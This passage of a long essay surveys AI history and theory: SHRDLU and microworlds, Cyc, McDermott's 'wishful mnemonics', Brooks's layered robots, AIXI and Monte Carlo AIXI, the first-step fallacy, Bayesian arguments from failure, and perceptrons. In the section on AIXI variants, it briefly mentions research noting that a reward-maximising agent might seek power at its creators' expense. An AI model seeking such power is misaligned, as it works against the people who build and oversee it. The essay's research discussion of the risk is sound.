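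John McCarthy replied separately in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, pointing out that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with AI and cited authors without citing specific papers. He also objected that the three categories left out the subject he considered central to AI, the study of problem solving in its own right, whether by machines or animals.

McCarthy and Sutherland were right that a science of problem solving is a reasonable goal, but this doesn't answer the complaint about search. Lighthill was right about the methods of his day, and Deep Blue's reliance on chess-specific shortcuts partly supports him. But AlphaZero learned for itself which moves were worth examining, which shows that programmers don't always have to supply the shortcuts by hand, as they did in 1973. Lighthill was also wrong that researchers would give up on general machines.

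### Knowledge that nobody could list

Even a fast enough search would not have enabled a program to answer questions about stories for young children, which were Minsky and Papert's own test case. In one of these stories, a fox praises a crow's voice so that the crow will sing and drop the meat in its beak. A child who understands the story can say whether the fox really thought the crow had a lovely voice. Minsky and Papert pointed out that rewriting the story in very simple grammar wouldn't help a computer answer that question. The program needs knowledge about flattery, which in turn requires the knowledge that people say things for reasons other than to state facts.

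In another story, a girl called Janet tells Bill that his ball isn't very good and offers him a lollipop for it. A program has to infer that she wants the ball and is bargaining for it, and that Bill may realise this. It would be wrong to record that the ball is bad, or even that Janet thinks it is.

This shows why the microworlds were so hard to join together. When a user told SHRDLU "the blue pyramid is mine", it stored the claim without question, which works in a world where nobody lies. Connecting SHRDLU to a microworld of bargaining would have meant changing this rule as well as adding facts about lollipops. If every microworld might need adjusting to every other, joining 10 of them would mean checking 45 pairs, and joining 100 would mean checking 4,950.

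Minsky and Papert knew that the catalogue of knowledge would be large, but insisted that it wasn't endless. Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down common-sense knowledge by hand, came closest to testing this. Its staff entered far more than a million statements over the following decades without producing a general intelligence. This is strong evidence against the estimate of a million, but weaker evidence against the knowledge strategy as a whole, because Minsky and Papert always said that the organisation of the knowledge mattered as much as the amount.

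Programs that learned from examples still had this problem as long as programmers chose their concepts. Patrick Winston, also at MIT, wrote a program that learned what a "column" was from pictures of stacked blocks. It received columns with three blocks, then one with four. The program's only category that included both three and four was "integer", so its definition of a column came to allow any number of blocks. Minsky and Papert wrote that whether this was too rash depended on what else the program contained. If Winston had included the concept "small integer", the definition could have been narrower.

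Even a program with a perfect list of facts would need a way to pick out the ones that matter at a given moment. Winograd gave the example of someone who says, "I dropped a bottle of Coke on the table and it broke." "It" probably refers to the table if the speaker has just asked for the tool box, and to the bottle if the speaker has just asked for furniture polish. We have to guess what the speaker is trying to do, and Winograd admitted that SHRDLU made only the most primitive use of such reasoning.

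### Names that promise too much

Drew McDermott, who had written a language program at MIT himself, blamed some of the field's troubles on the names programmers gave their code. In a 1976 paper, *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, he called them "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a readable label for a piece of a program. The label's meaning doesn't affect what the computer does, so a programmer can call any procedure UNDERSTAND without making it understand anything. A blog post, *wishful mnemonics* (2023), quotes McDermott's suggestion that programmers call the procedure G0034 instead and see whether they can still convince anyone that it does part of what understanding requires.

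Parts of SHRDLU pass this test. A procedure called CLEARTOP checks whether anything is on top of a block, moves it away if so, and repeats until the block is clear. The job is so simple that the name describes it accurately, and the procedure would still clear the block if we called it G0034.

Other descriptions of SHRDLU are less accurate. When the user claimed to own the blue pyramid, the program printed "I UNDERSTAND", but "fact stored" would have been more accurate. It could also explain its actions. When the user kept asking why it had moved a pyramid, it answered that it was to get rid of it, then to clear a cube, then to build a stack, and finally "BECAUSE YOU ASKED ME TO". Winograd commented that this gave the system some understanding of its own motives. The program had a record of which goal had led to which, and each "why" moved it one step up the record. This is useful, and probably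 part of what people do when they explain themselves, but a record of goals is much less than a motive.

Winograd described SHRDLU more carefully than many of his readers did. He put "understands" in quotation marks when he introduced the program, and warned that the appearance of a program's output can be deceptive. He also noted that he had replaced some symbols in the original code with more readable ones for publication. Even so, nearly thirty years later, the introduction to his published interview with Vendelø says that SHRDLU "really understands this world".

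Ireson-Paine's *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* mentions another habit that McDermott criticised. A researcher lists the faults of a program's first version, then carries on as though a second version without them already existed. This closely resembles the first-step fallacy, the assumption that an early success is the first step on a continuous path to the goal.

Bad names made it harder for people to see how far SHRDLU was from general intelligence, though they didn't make it any less capable. A forum post, *SHRDLU, understanding, anthropomorphisation and hindsight bias*, argues that the distance wasn't obvious at the time, and that we should try to imagine how SHRDLU looked to its builders. That is a fair defence of anyone who only saw the conversation. Minsky and Papert have less of an excuse, since they wrote in 1971 that their programs were toys that could each do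 one kind of thing.

### A whole creature instead of a human skill

In 1978 the philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested a different way to simplify, in a short commentary called *Why not the whole iguana?* AI researchers had been studying small pieces of human intelligence, such as playing chess or talking about blocks, separately. Dennett proposed that they model the whole of a much simpler animal. It could even be imaginary, such as a three-wheeled Martian iguana, as long as it had to perceive its surroundings and look after itself. Researchers would then have to make its abilities work together from the start.

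The roboticist Rodney Brooks turned a similar idea into a research programme at MIT. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) and *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), he argued that the makers of microworlds had done the difficult part themselves, because a programmer who describes a room as a list of blocks and positions has already decided what the objects are and which of their features matter. He also pointed out that evolution took far longer to produce animals that could see and move than to get from those animals to humans who play chess. He concluded that seeing and moving were the harder problems and that researchers should start with them.

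Brooks's robots had no central database like SHRDLU's. He preferred to use the world as its own model, so a robot would check its sensors again to detect whether something was in the way. He built the control system in layers. In his first robot, Allen, the lowest layer kept the robot from hitting things, the next made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Each layer connected sensors to motors, and a higher layer could override the ones below. If the higher layers failed, the robot could still avoid walls.

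Later robots did more. Brooks's student Jonathan Connell built Herbert, which drove around the laboratory's offices and collected empty drink cans from desks. Genghis had six legs, walked over rough ground and followed people by detecting their body heat. It used 57 very simple control units and had no overall plan for walking. Another of Brooks's students, Maja Matarić, built Toto, which learned the landmarks in its surroundings and could find its way back to them.

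This approach avoided much of what had gone wrong with microworlds. The robots searched very little through possible plans, so combinatorial explosion was less of a problem, and they didn't need a complete list of the objects in an office. Misleading names were also less of a danger, since anyone watching could see whether a module called AVOID kept the robot from hitting the wall.

Brooks had trouble publishing the philosophical side of this work. In his blog post *Peer Review*, he recalls that one reviewer called an early version "an extended, wandering complaint". The practical side did very well. He writes in the same post that his layered control system led directly to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that had sold more than 30 million units by then, and that most video games now use a descendant of that system to control their characters.

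But the robots did not progress from insect-like to human-like behaviour. In 1991, Brooks himself asked how many layers an engineer could add before they interfered with one another too much, and how complicated behaviour could become without a central model of the world. The same year, the philosopher David Kirsh argued in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* that reacting to the present isn't enough for tasks that involve absent objects, distant plans or other people's beliefs. For example, Herbert couldn't plan to come back for a can on a later day, although it could take one that was in front of it.

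In 1993 Brooks's group moved on to Cog, a robot with a human-like head, arms and torso. It learned to follow moving objects with its eyes and reach for them, but it never came close to the abilities of a small child. The engineers still had to design most of each new behaviour by hand, as Winograd had done with each new concept. In a 2001 essay in *Nature*, Brooks conceded that nobody had built a robot that could pass as a living thing for more than a moment, and wondered whether the field was missing some basic idea.

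## Can the theory of a perfect agent be cut down to a working program?

Minsky and Papert simplified the world but kept the machine's ordinary limits. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, did the reverse in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2000). His theoretical agent, AIXI, can act in any world that a computer could simulate, but it needs unlimited computing power. Researchers have since reduced it to programs that learn small games, though these programs probably depend more on the techniques that replaced the parts of AIXI that are impossible to run than on the theory.

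### How AIXI chooses an action

AIXI works in a loop. In each cycle, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. Chess fits this pattern, with moves as actions, and so does driving, with steering as the action and the view of the road as the observation.

An agent that knew exactly how its environment worked could calculate the best action. AIXI lacks that knowledge, so it makes predictions using every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simpler programs count for more. Ray Solomonoff proposed this way of making predictions in 1964, and Hutter added the choice of actions.

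Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, write the rule for choosing an action like this:

aₜ* = arg max(aₜ) Σ(oₜrₜ) … max(aₜ₊ₘ) Σ(oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ) [rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

- t is the current cycle, and m is the number of further cycles the agent looks ahead.
- a, o and r are an action, an observation and a reward, and aₜ* is the action AIXI picks.
- q is a program that takes in actions and prints observations and rewards, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.
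- The last sum covers every q for which U(q, a₁…aₜ₊ₘ) = o₁r₁…oₜ₊ₘrₜ₊ₘ, where U is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program.
- Each Σ(or) adds up the things the environment might do next, each max takes the best action available at that point, and arg max returns the action that achieves the best total.

Suppose that only two programs are possible, and that both offer the agent a left and a right button.

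| Program | Length | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 | 4 |

A has four times the weight of B, so AIXI in effect gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%. If it looks only at the current cycle (m = 0), left is worth 1 and right is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so it presses left. If it also looks at the next cycle (m = 1), pressing left twice is worth 2. Pressing right first reveals which program is running. If it is B, AIXI presses right again and collects 8 in total, and if it is A, AIXI switches to left and collects 1. The expected total from pressing right first is therefore 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4, so it presses right. AIXI experiments when the expected gain from the information exceeds the reward it gives up, without needing a separate rule for exploration.

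AIXI also quickly learns to predict its environment. The Kolmogorov complexity of an environment μ, written K(μ), is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The total expected squared error of AIXI's predictions over its whole life is at most K(μ) ln 2. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, this limit is about 693, even over billions of cycles. But the guarantee only covers the actions AIXI takes. Hutter pointed out that it doesn't ensure good predictions about the alternatives, and so doesn't ensure the best choice of action. *From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper, explains that AIXI is still optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, although another agent may do better in a particular one.

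### Why no computer can run it

To add up the weights, a computer would have to determine which programs eventually produce the history so far. Some programs run forever without finishing their output, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify all of them. A computer could approach the right weights by running more programs for longer, but it could never calculate how close it was.

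Planning would take too much computation even with the right weights. In a small maze with four actions and 16 possible observations, looking eight cycles ahead means comparing (4 × 16)⁸, or about 280 trillion, possible futures.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, described a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXItl. It only uses programs of at most l bits, and gives each of them t steps of computation per cycle:

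1. Before it starts, AIXItl goes through every possible proof up to a chosen length. It keeps each program that has a proof that it never overstates the reward it can expect.
2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs. Each one proposes an action and states how much reward it expects.
4. It carries out the proposal with the highest stated reward.

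The proofs prevent a bad program from winning with an inflated estimate. By this standard, AIXItl does at least as well as any other program within the same limits, if a short enough proof about that program exists.

The computation time per cycle is proportional to t × 2ˡ, after an enormous initial search for proofs. A length limit of 100 bits, about as much information as 12 typed characters, allows about 10³⁰ programs. A computer that ran a billion of them a second would take 40 trillion years to choose one action. Hutter accepted that a direct implementation was possible at best for "small-scale (toy) environments".

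### A score based on the same idea

Shane Legg and Hutter turned the theory into a definition of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Informally, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the total reward it can expect in environment μ, and the sum covers every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent scores well by doing well in many environments, and simple environments count for more.

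Deep Blue scores very badly. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect chess could add no more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to its score, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation. This learner would be hopeless at chess, but it scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

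This score precisely defines the difference between narrow and general systems, but nobody can calculate it exactly because K is not computable. The score also might not match our ordinary idea of intelligence. Legg and Hutter thought that humans, whose brains are specialised for human senses, might not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### What Monte Carlo AIXI replaced

Veness and colleagues built the first practical approximation of AIXI and ran it on an ordinary workstation. They had to replace both AIXI's sum over all programs and its exact planning.

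They used a method called context tree weighting in place of the sum over programs. It treats the agent's experience as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. One tree might use only the last bit, and another might also check the bit before it if the last one was 0. The method counts how often 0 and 1 followed each situation that a tree distinguishes. After a zeros and b ones, it predicts a 1 with probability (b + ½)/(a + b + 1), so three zeros and a single one give 0.3. It then averages the predictions of all trees up to a chosen depth, giving smaller trees more weight. There are far too many trees to check one by one, but they overlap so much that the time needed grows only in proportion to the depth. In these experiments, the trees could look back 32 to 96 bits.

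The program plans with Monte Carlo tree search, a relative of the search in AlphaZero. It uses its learned model to simulate hundreds or thousands of possible futures. It mostly simulates actions that have gone well so far, but also returns to actions it has rarely tried. With unlimited simulations, it would arrive at the exact answer.

The team tested the program on eight small games. They also ran it with a cruder planner, which tried each possible next action, followed it with random ones, and averaged the results.

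| Game | Average reward per cycle | With the cruder planner | Cycles of experience | Search time per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-cell maze | 0.50 | 0.50 | 5,000 | 0.1 s |
| Cheese maze | 1.28 | 1.25 | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Tiger | 1.12 | 1.11 | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Extended Tiger | 3.97 | −0.97 | 50,000 | 12.6 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.24 | 0.24 | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Noughts and crosses | 0.60 | 0.59 | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
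| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.25 | 0.20 | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| Kuhn poker | 0.06 | 0.06 | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

These scores are close to the best possible. In noughts and crosses, for example, a win was worth 2 points and took at least three moves, so no player could average more than 0.67 points per move. But the program needed half a million cycles to learn the game, even against an opponent that moved at random. It needed five million to learn Kuhn poker, which uses a deck of three cards.

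The program also played a version of Pac-Man in which it could see only what was nearby or in a straight line from it. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. As with AlphaZero and MuZero, the same method worked for different games, but the program learned each game separately, and the researchers chose its memory and planning depth for each one.

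### Did the theory or the substitutes do the work?

Swapping the planner was an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to see how much the rest depends on it. In six of the eight games, the cruder planner scored within 0.03 of the original. It failed badly only in Extended Tiger, where the player must sit and listen to learn which of two doors hides a tiger, then stand up before opening one. Veness and colleagues concluded that, in such modest games, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

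Most of the credit therefore goes to the context trees. They come partly from the theory, since AIXI also averages over many models and favours simple ones. But AIXI is universal because it includes every program, and the researchers had to give that up. The trees work well when recent events are enough to predict what comes next. The team wrote that it would be unrealistic to expect their program to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it try random actions while learning, because it couldn't look far enough ahead to work out when experimenting was worthwhile.

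The program did at least as well as two other learning programs, U-Tree and Active-LZ, in every game where the team could compare them. This is good evidence that it learned well, but it differed from the other two in too many ways to tell which part of it was responsible.

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) provided better evidence that the method was general. Legg and Veness generated thousands of environments by writing random programs in a tiny programming language, so nobody had picked games that suited the agent. Monte Carlo AIXI scored highest of the six agents tested in runs of 100,000 cycles, but it learned slowly and lost this advantage in shorter runs. More planning consistently raised its score. The test favours short programs, as AIXI does, so a high score doesn't show that the real world favours them too.

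### The case for starting with unlimited computing power

Claude Shannon had approached chess in a similar way in 1950. A machine with unlimited time could follow every continuation to the end of the game, then work backwards to find the best move. Shannon estimated that there were about 10¹²⁰ continuations, so no real machine could do this. A practical program would have to stop after a few moves and estimate how good each position was, for example by counting pieces. Deep Blue still worked this way in 1997. Shannon's impossible program was useful because it made clear what practical programs had to approximate.

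Hutter made a similar argument about intelligence. Unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car, because it is hard even to say exactly what the driving problem is. If we couldn't write a program for a task even with an infinitely fast computer, better hardware won't be enough, because we are also missing an idea. Hutter offered AIXI as the missing definition of intelligence.

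This is a good reason to want such a definition, but it doesn't show that approximating the definition is a good way to build anything. Practical chess programs put most of their knowledge into estimating how good a position was, which Shannon's perfect player had no need to do. AIXI may leave out even more. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that it ignores the computation saved by working something out once and reusing the result. A person who has learned long division doesn't reinvent it for every problem, but an agent with unlimited computing power would lose nothing by doing so. Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, and by that definition AIXI avoids the problem by assuming unlimited computing power.

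Hutter considered the possibility that evolution had built so much useful information into us that nobody could derive an efficient algorithm from a simple definition. Later work gives this worry some support. *From AGI to ASI* notes that brute-force approximations need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence. In *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, a thesis supervised by Hutter, Majeed (2021) judged existing designs for general agents to be usually incomputable or intractable, and looked instead for ways to compress an agent's history into a manageable number of states. Large language models are more loosely connected to the theory. Predicting text is closely related to compressing it, which links their training to Solomonoff's work, but their developers did not arrive at them by scaling down AIXI.

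### Simple in which language?

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. This matters little for an agent that only makes predictions, because changing the language adds at most a fixed number of errors, as *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains. It matters more for an agent that acts, because the choice of language can cause the agent to get stuck.

Suppose another language keeps the two button programs at the same lengths but also has a one-bit program, C. Under C, left pays 1 until the agent presses right, and then neither button ever pays again. C has a weight of 1/2, far more than A and B combined, so AIXI always presses left, however far ahead it looks. Left pays 1 under all three programs, so the agent never gets evidence against C. If B is true, the agent misses 3 points in every cycle forever. A predictor doesn't have this problem because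 it finds out the right answer whatever it guessed, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it took.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that problems of this kind undermine every existing sense in which AIXI was supposed to be optimal. They also showed that the Legg-Hutter score is "entirely subjective", because it depends on the choice of language. They still thought AIXI might serve as a gold standard, but only relative to that choice. Legg and Veness had hoped that any fairly simple and natural language would give sensible results. The language they tried did, but it is only one example.

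Michael Timothy Bennett thinks the mistake is more basic. In *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), he calls it "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body. A program's performance also depends on its hardware and the world around it, so he thinks it makes no sense to call the program intelligent by itself. He argues that a short description need not have anything to do with how the world works. Instead of the simplest hypothesis, he would choose the "weakest", the one that imposes the fewest constraints while still meeting the requirements. He reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, this improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500% over choosing the simplest.

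Leike and Hutter's proofs support Bennett's complaint about simplicity, but there is much less evidence for his alternative. That evidence comes from binary arithmetic, which is a toy problem. He describes how to find the weakest hypothesis within a given language, so somebody still has to choose the language. He also accepts that simple hypotheses tend to generalise well.

### An agent outside its world

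AIXI is also like someone playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can damage the player's brain. The embedded-agency objection is that a real machine is part of its world and can run out of power, break, or have its program changed. Hutter discussed one case in 2003, a robot that works perfectly until its battery is nearly empty and then stops for good. The robot can't learn from this mistake, so its designers have to build in a way for it to keep itself running.

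AIXI can't simply include itself in its model of the world, because its hypotheses are all programs and AIXI is not computable. The most obvious repair is to predict the agent's actions and observations together, as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that this version can fail to learn even a world that just copies each action back to the agent, if an adversary chooses the actions. Adjusting the probabilities fixes this for worlds without randomness. Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure.

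Other variants change more of the theory. Reflective AIXI, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives both the agent and its hypotheses access to an imaginary device called an oracle, so that the agent's hypotheses can include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an excellent approach, and an algorithm can approximate it more and more closely. But it still assumes unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how such an agent would handle self-improvement. Self-AIXI learns to predict its own actions and uses them to avoid an exhaustive search, according to *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025). AIQI, from *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), predicts how much reward an action will lead to, without modelling the environment.

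*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward with more general goals, partly because an agent that maximised reward might seek power at its creators' expense. Ebtekar and Cohen also addressed safety with Golden Handcuffs, a cautious agent that explores with a mentor's guidance. They proved that, under their assumptions, it performs well and avoids certain bad events, but *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) notes that they left computable approximations for future work.

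## What do early success and long failure prove?

SHRDLU, Brooks's robots and Monte Carlo AIXI all worked on a small scale, and none of them grew into a general system. Early success like theirs is a reason to expect further progress only if the remaining obstacles resemble the ones researchers have already overcome. Later failure to generalize, even over decades, is weak evidence against an approach that never had a fair chance.

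### The first-step fallacy

Researchers in the 1950s made quick progress on machine translation by storing a dictionary in a computer and replacing words one at a time. Many of them thought a complete system was close. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959) that their idea couldn't work. His best-known example is "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. We know that "pen" means a playpen because toy boxes don't fit inside writing pens. A bigger dictionary would list both meanings but wouldn't help a program choose between them.

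Bar-Hillel later made a more general criticism, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus quotes in his 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that going from not doing a thing at all to doing it a little is a much smaller step than going from there to doing it well. He complained that AI researchers get a computer to do something new and then assume that the rest is only an exercise in technical ability.

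Dreyfus had already found this sequence in much of the field in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation. Programs that played games, solved problems or translated had early successes, then ran into unexpected difficulties. Programs that recognised patterns had been hard to write from the start. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960, his team's program lost to a ten-year-old beginner. The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flying to the moon.

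Dreyfus called this mistake the first-step fallacy, a name he took from Bar-Hillel. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell quotes his 2012 definition of it as the claim that AI researchers have been "inching along a continuum" since their first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. She adds that people described Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3 as steps along this continuum.

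Dreyfus's version is harsher than Bar-Hillel's. Bar-Hillel thought that researchers underestimated how hard the later steps would be, while Dreyfus doubted that there were any later steps. Calling a program a first step assumes that more steps like it would reach the goal. Early progress doesn't show this, just as a person climbing a tree gets closer to the moon with every branch but can't reach it by climbing.

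A first step is good evidence of later success when we know that the remaining obstacles are of the same kind as those already overcome. Ross Quillian wrote a program that stored the meanings of 50 to 60 words as a network of linked concepts. Dreyfus rightly asked whether the amount of stored data grew in proportion to the number of words or exponentially, which nobody had reported. If it grew in proportion, success with 60 words would be good evidence about 60,000, and most of what remained would be labour, but if it grew exponentially, that success would be almost no evidence at all.

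Suppose we start out 30% confident that an approach could lead to general intelligence, and we think an approach that could do so would produce a working toy 95% of the time. If 80% of hopeless approaches also produce one, seeing a working toy should raise our confidence only to 34%. If only 20% of them do, it should rise to 67%. So a working toy is strong evidence only if a hopeless approach would probably have failed to produce one.

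### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, who was building microworlds at MIT while Dreyfus taught philosophy there, thought Dreyfus made the opposite mistake of reading too much into failure. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Papert ridiculed Dreyfus for many pages but also made several good arguments.

Dreyfus had written that no chess program could play even at an amateur level. In 1967, Papert arranged for him to play a program written by Richard Greenblatt, and Dreyfus lost badly. The loss mattered because Dreyfus had claimed that AI had nearly reached a boundary between the activities digital computers could handle and those they couldn't. Papert asked why anyone should trust Dreyfus's way of locating that boundary if he had been wrong about chess.

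Dreyfus had put draughts on the easy side of this boundary and chess on the hard side. He believed a draughts program could explore every possibility up to 20 moves ahead. Papert pointed out that this was impossible. With an average of seven legal moves per turn, there are 7²⁰, or about 80 quadrillion, sequences of 20 moves, and a computer that checked a million of them a second would need about 2,500 years. Draughts programs couldn't search everything either, so the two games differed only in degree.

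Papert also complained that Dreyfus never asked how big the computers were. Even if a task was beyond the machines of the 1950s, a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity might manage it. The experiments Dreyfus discussed had taken less programming effort than creating a new programming language, so their failure was weak evidence about what was possible. For example, Dreyfus had been discouraged that a robot at MIT took minutes to pick up a block. The researchers had chosen a slow electronic eye because it was easy to program, and they cut the time by a factor of ten while his paper was in press.

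Papert listed four kinds of barrier that can stop a project:

- Turing barriers are things that no finite machine can do.
- Theory barriers are gaps in what researchers currently understand.
- Economic barriers are shortages of money, programming time or computer memory.
- People barriers are shortages of researchers with the right knowledge and interests.

He thought that Dreyfus saw a Turing barrier where there were mostly economic and people barriers.

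Papert was right about chess, where most of the remaining obstacles were of the same kind. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline, largely through faster search and better scoring of positions. Dreyfus was right that the programs of the 1960s wouldn't grow into programs that understood ordinary language. But he also predicted that no digital computer would get far with natural language, and that researchers would need an entirely different sort of machine. Large language models run on digital computers and easily interpret the box-in-the-pen sentence. Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel each found a serious obstacle for particular methods and mistook it for an obstacle to the whole project.

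### The argument from elapsed time

In 2013, Richard Kennaway similarly treated failure as evidence when he complained that embodied cognition had been around long enough that it should have shown results by then. Someone objected that this was an equally good argument against AGI in general, since nobody had built an AGI either.

Kennaway replied that "AGI in general" is unlimited in breadth, so a lack of success so far implies nothing beyond a lack of success so far. Flying machines didn't exist either until somebody made one. Embodiment, by contrast, was one definite approach that researchers had pursued for at least 30 years, and he doubted that it had contributed even to narrow AI. (This last point was wrong, since the Roomba had been on sale for more than a decade.)

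Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows what the argument needs. Let p be our initial confidence that an approach works, and s the chance that a working approach would have shown clear success by now. Assume that an approach that doesn't work never shows such success. If we have seen none so far, our confidence should become

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If 30 of 100 approaches work, p is 30%. If s is 20%, 6 of the 30 would have succeeded by now, leaving 24 working approaches among the 94 that have not succeeded. Our confidence that one of these works falls only slightly, to about 26%. If s is 90%, 27 would have succeeded, leaving 3 working approaches among 73, and our confidence falls to about 4%.

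Thirty years of failure can therefore be almost irrelevant or nearly decisive as evidence against an approach, depending on whether it had the computing power, data and effort it needed. The number of years is only a rough guide to these. An approach that a few students pursue for decades on slow computers may have had less of a chance than one that a large company pursues for six months.

The calculation also applies to the objection about AGI. Someone in 2013 might have been 95% confident that AGI was possible, but have thought that even if it was, there was only a 5% chance anyone would have built it yet. The absence of AGI would then lower their confidence to 94.8%. So the argument can count heavily against embodiment and barely at all against AGI, as Kennaway said. It counts so little against AGI because researchers had properly tried only a few of the possible approaches, not simply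 because there are many of them. If anything, having many approaches gives AGI more chances to have appeared already.

Searching for a lost object works in much the same way. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a key is in one of six drawers, with 10% for each drawer, and a 40% chance that it isn't in the desk at all. After three empty drawers, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen to 43%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 14%. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, describe this combination as psychologically counterintuitive. In AI, a failed approach can likewise make each untried one more promising while making success less likely overall. But researchers can rarely be sure that they have fully explored an approach, whereas we can see when a drawer is empty.

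Papert's barriers help estimate s. If the main barriers were economic, a working approach could easily have gone unnoticed, so failure is weak evidence. s should be much higher if researchers had plenty of money, computing power and talent.

Supporters of any failed approach can use this as an excuse by saying that they needed a bigger computer. The claim is more convincing if they say in advance how much would be enough. Minsky and Papert estimated a million statements, which is why Cyc's failure is much stronger evidence than the failure of a program with a few hundred facts.

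### Neural networks, from the perceptron to language models

The perceptron is an early neural network that learns to sort patterns. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it in the 1950s. In its simplest form, it multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. When it makes a mistake, a learning rule adjusts the weights. Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, tell its history in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, a 1988 essay. By 1956, Rosenblatt could train a perceptron to separate some kinds of patterns, and in 1959 he called it the first machine "capable of having original ideas".

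In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert proved that perceptrons have severe limits. In a simple example, a perceptron should output 1 only if exactly one of two lights is on. Its weights for the two lights are a and b, and its threshold is t.

1. When both lights are off, the total is 0. The output should be 0, so t can't be less than 0.
2. When only one light is on, the output should be 1, so a and b must each be greater than t.
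3. Therefore a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least as large as t.
4. But when both lights are on, the output should be 0, so a + b can't be greater than t.

The last two lines contradict each other, so no choice of weights works. A second layer solves the problem. If an extra unit turns on only when both lights are on, we can give each light a weight of 1, the extra unit a weight of −2, and the output a threshold of ½. The totals for no lights, one light and two lights are then 0, 1 and 0, as required.

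Minsky and Papert's proofs covered only networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Their "intuitive judgment" was that adding layers would be sterile, and they called for research to confirm or reject it. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, almost everyone in AI treated the question as settled. Rosenblatt lost his funding, and by 1970 only a few small, poorly funded groups were still working on neural networks. Dreyfus and Dreyfus thought it had been too early to give up on either neural networks or the rival approach, programs that reasoned with symbols.

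Only a year before the book appeared, Papert had told Dreyfus that a much bigger computer might succeed where a small one failed, but he was less patient with neural networks. In the 1968 memo, he had dismissed as romantics the people who expected intelligence to emerge from randomly connected, self-organising machines. Dreyfus was more cautious. *What Computers Can't Do* calls enthusiasm for perceptrons a perfect illustration of the first-step fallacy, but Dreyfus concedes in a later note that a sufficiently complex neural network might still be able to learn.

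Both of Dreyfus's remarks hold up well. Rosenblatt was right that learning machines had a great future, but the perceptron of 1959 wasn't good evidence for it, because the next obstacle, finding a practical way to train several layers at once, was of a different kind. Rosenblatt had worked on an early version of backpropagation, which traces an error back through the layers to work out how to change each weight. But the modern method became popular only after David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published a paper on it in 1986.

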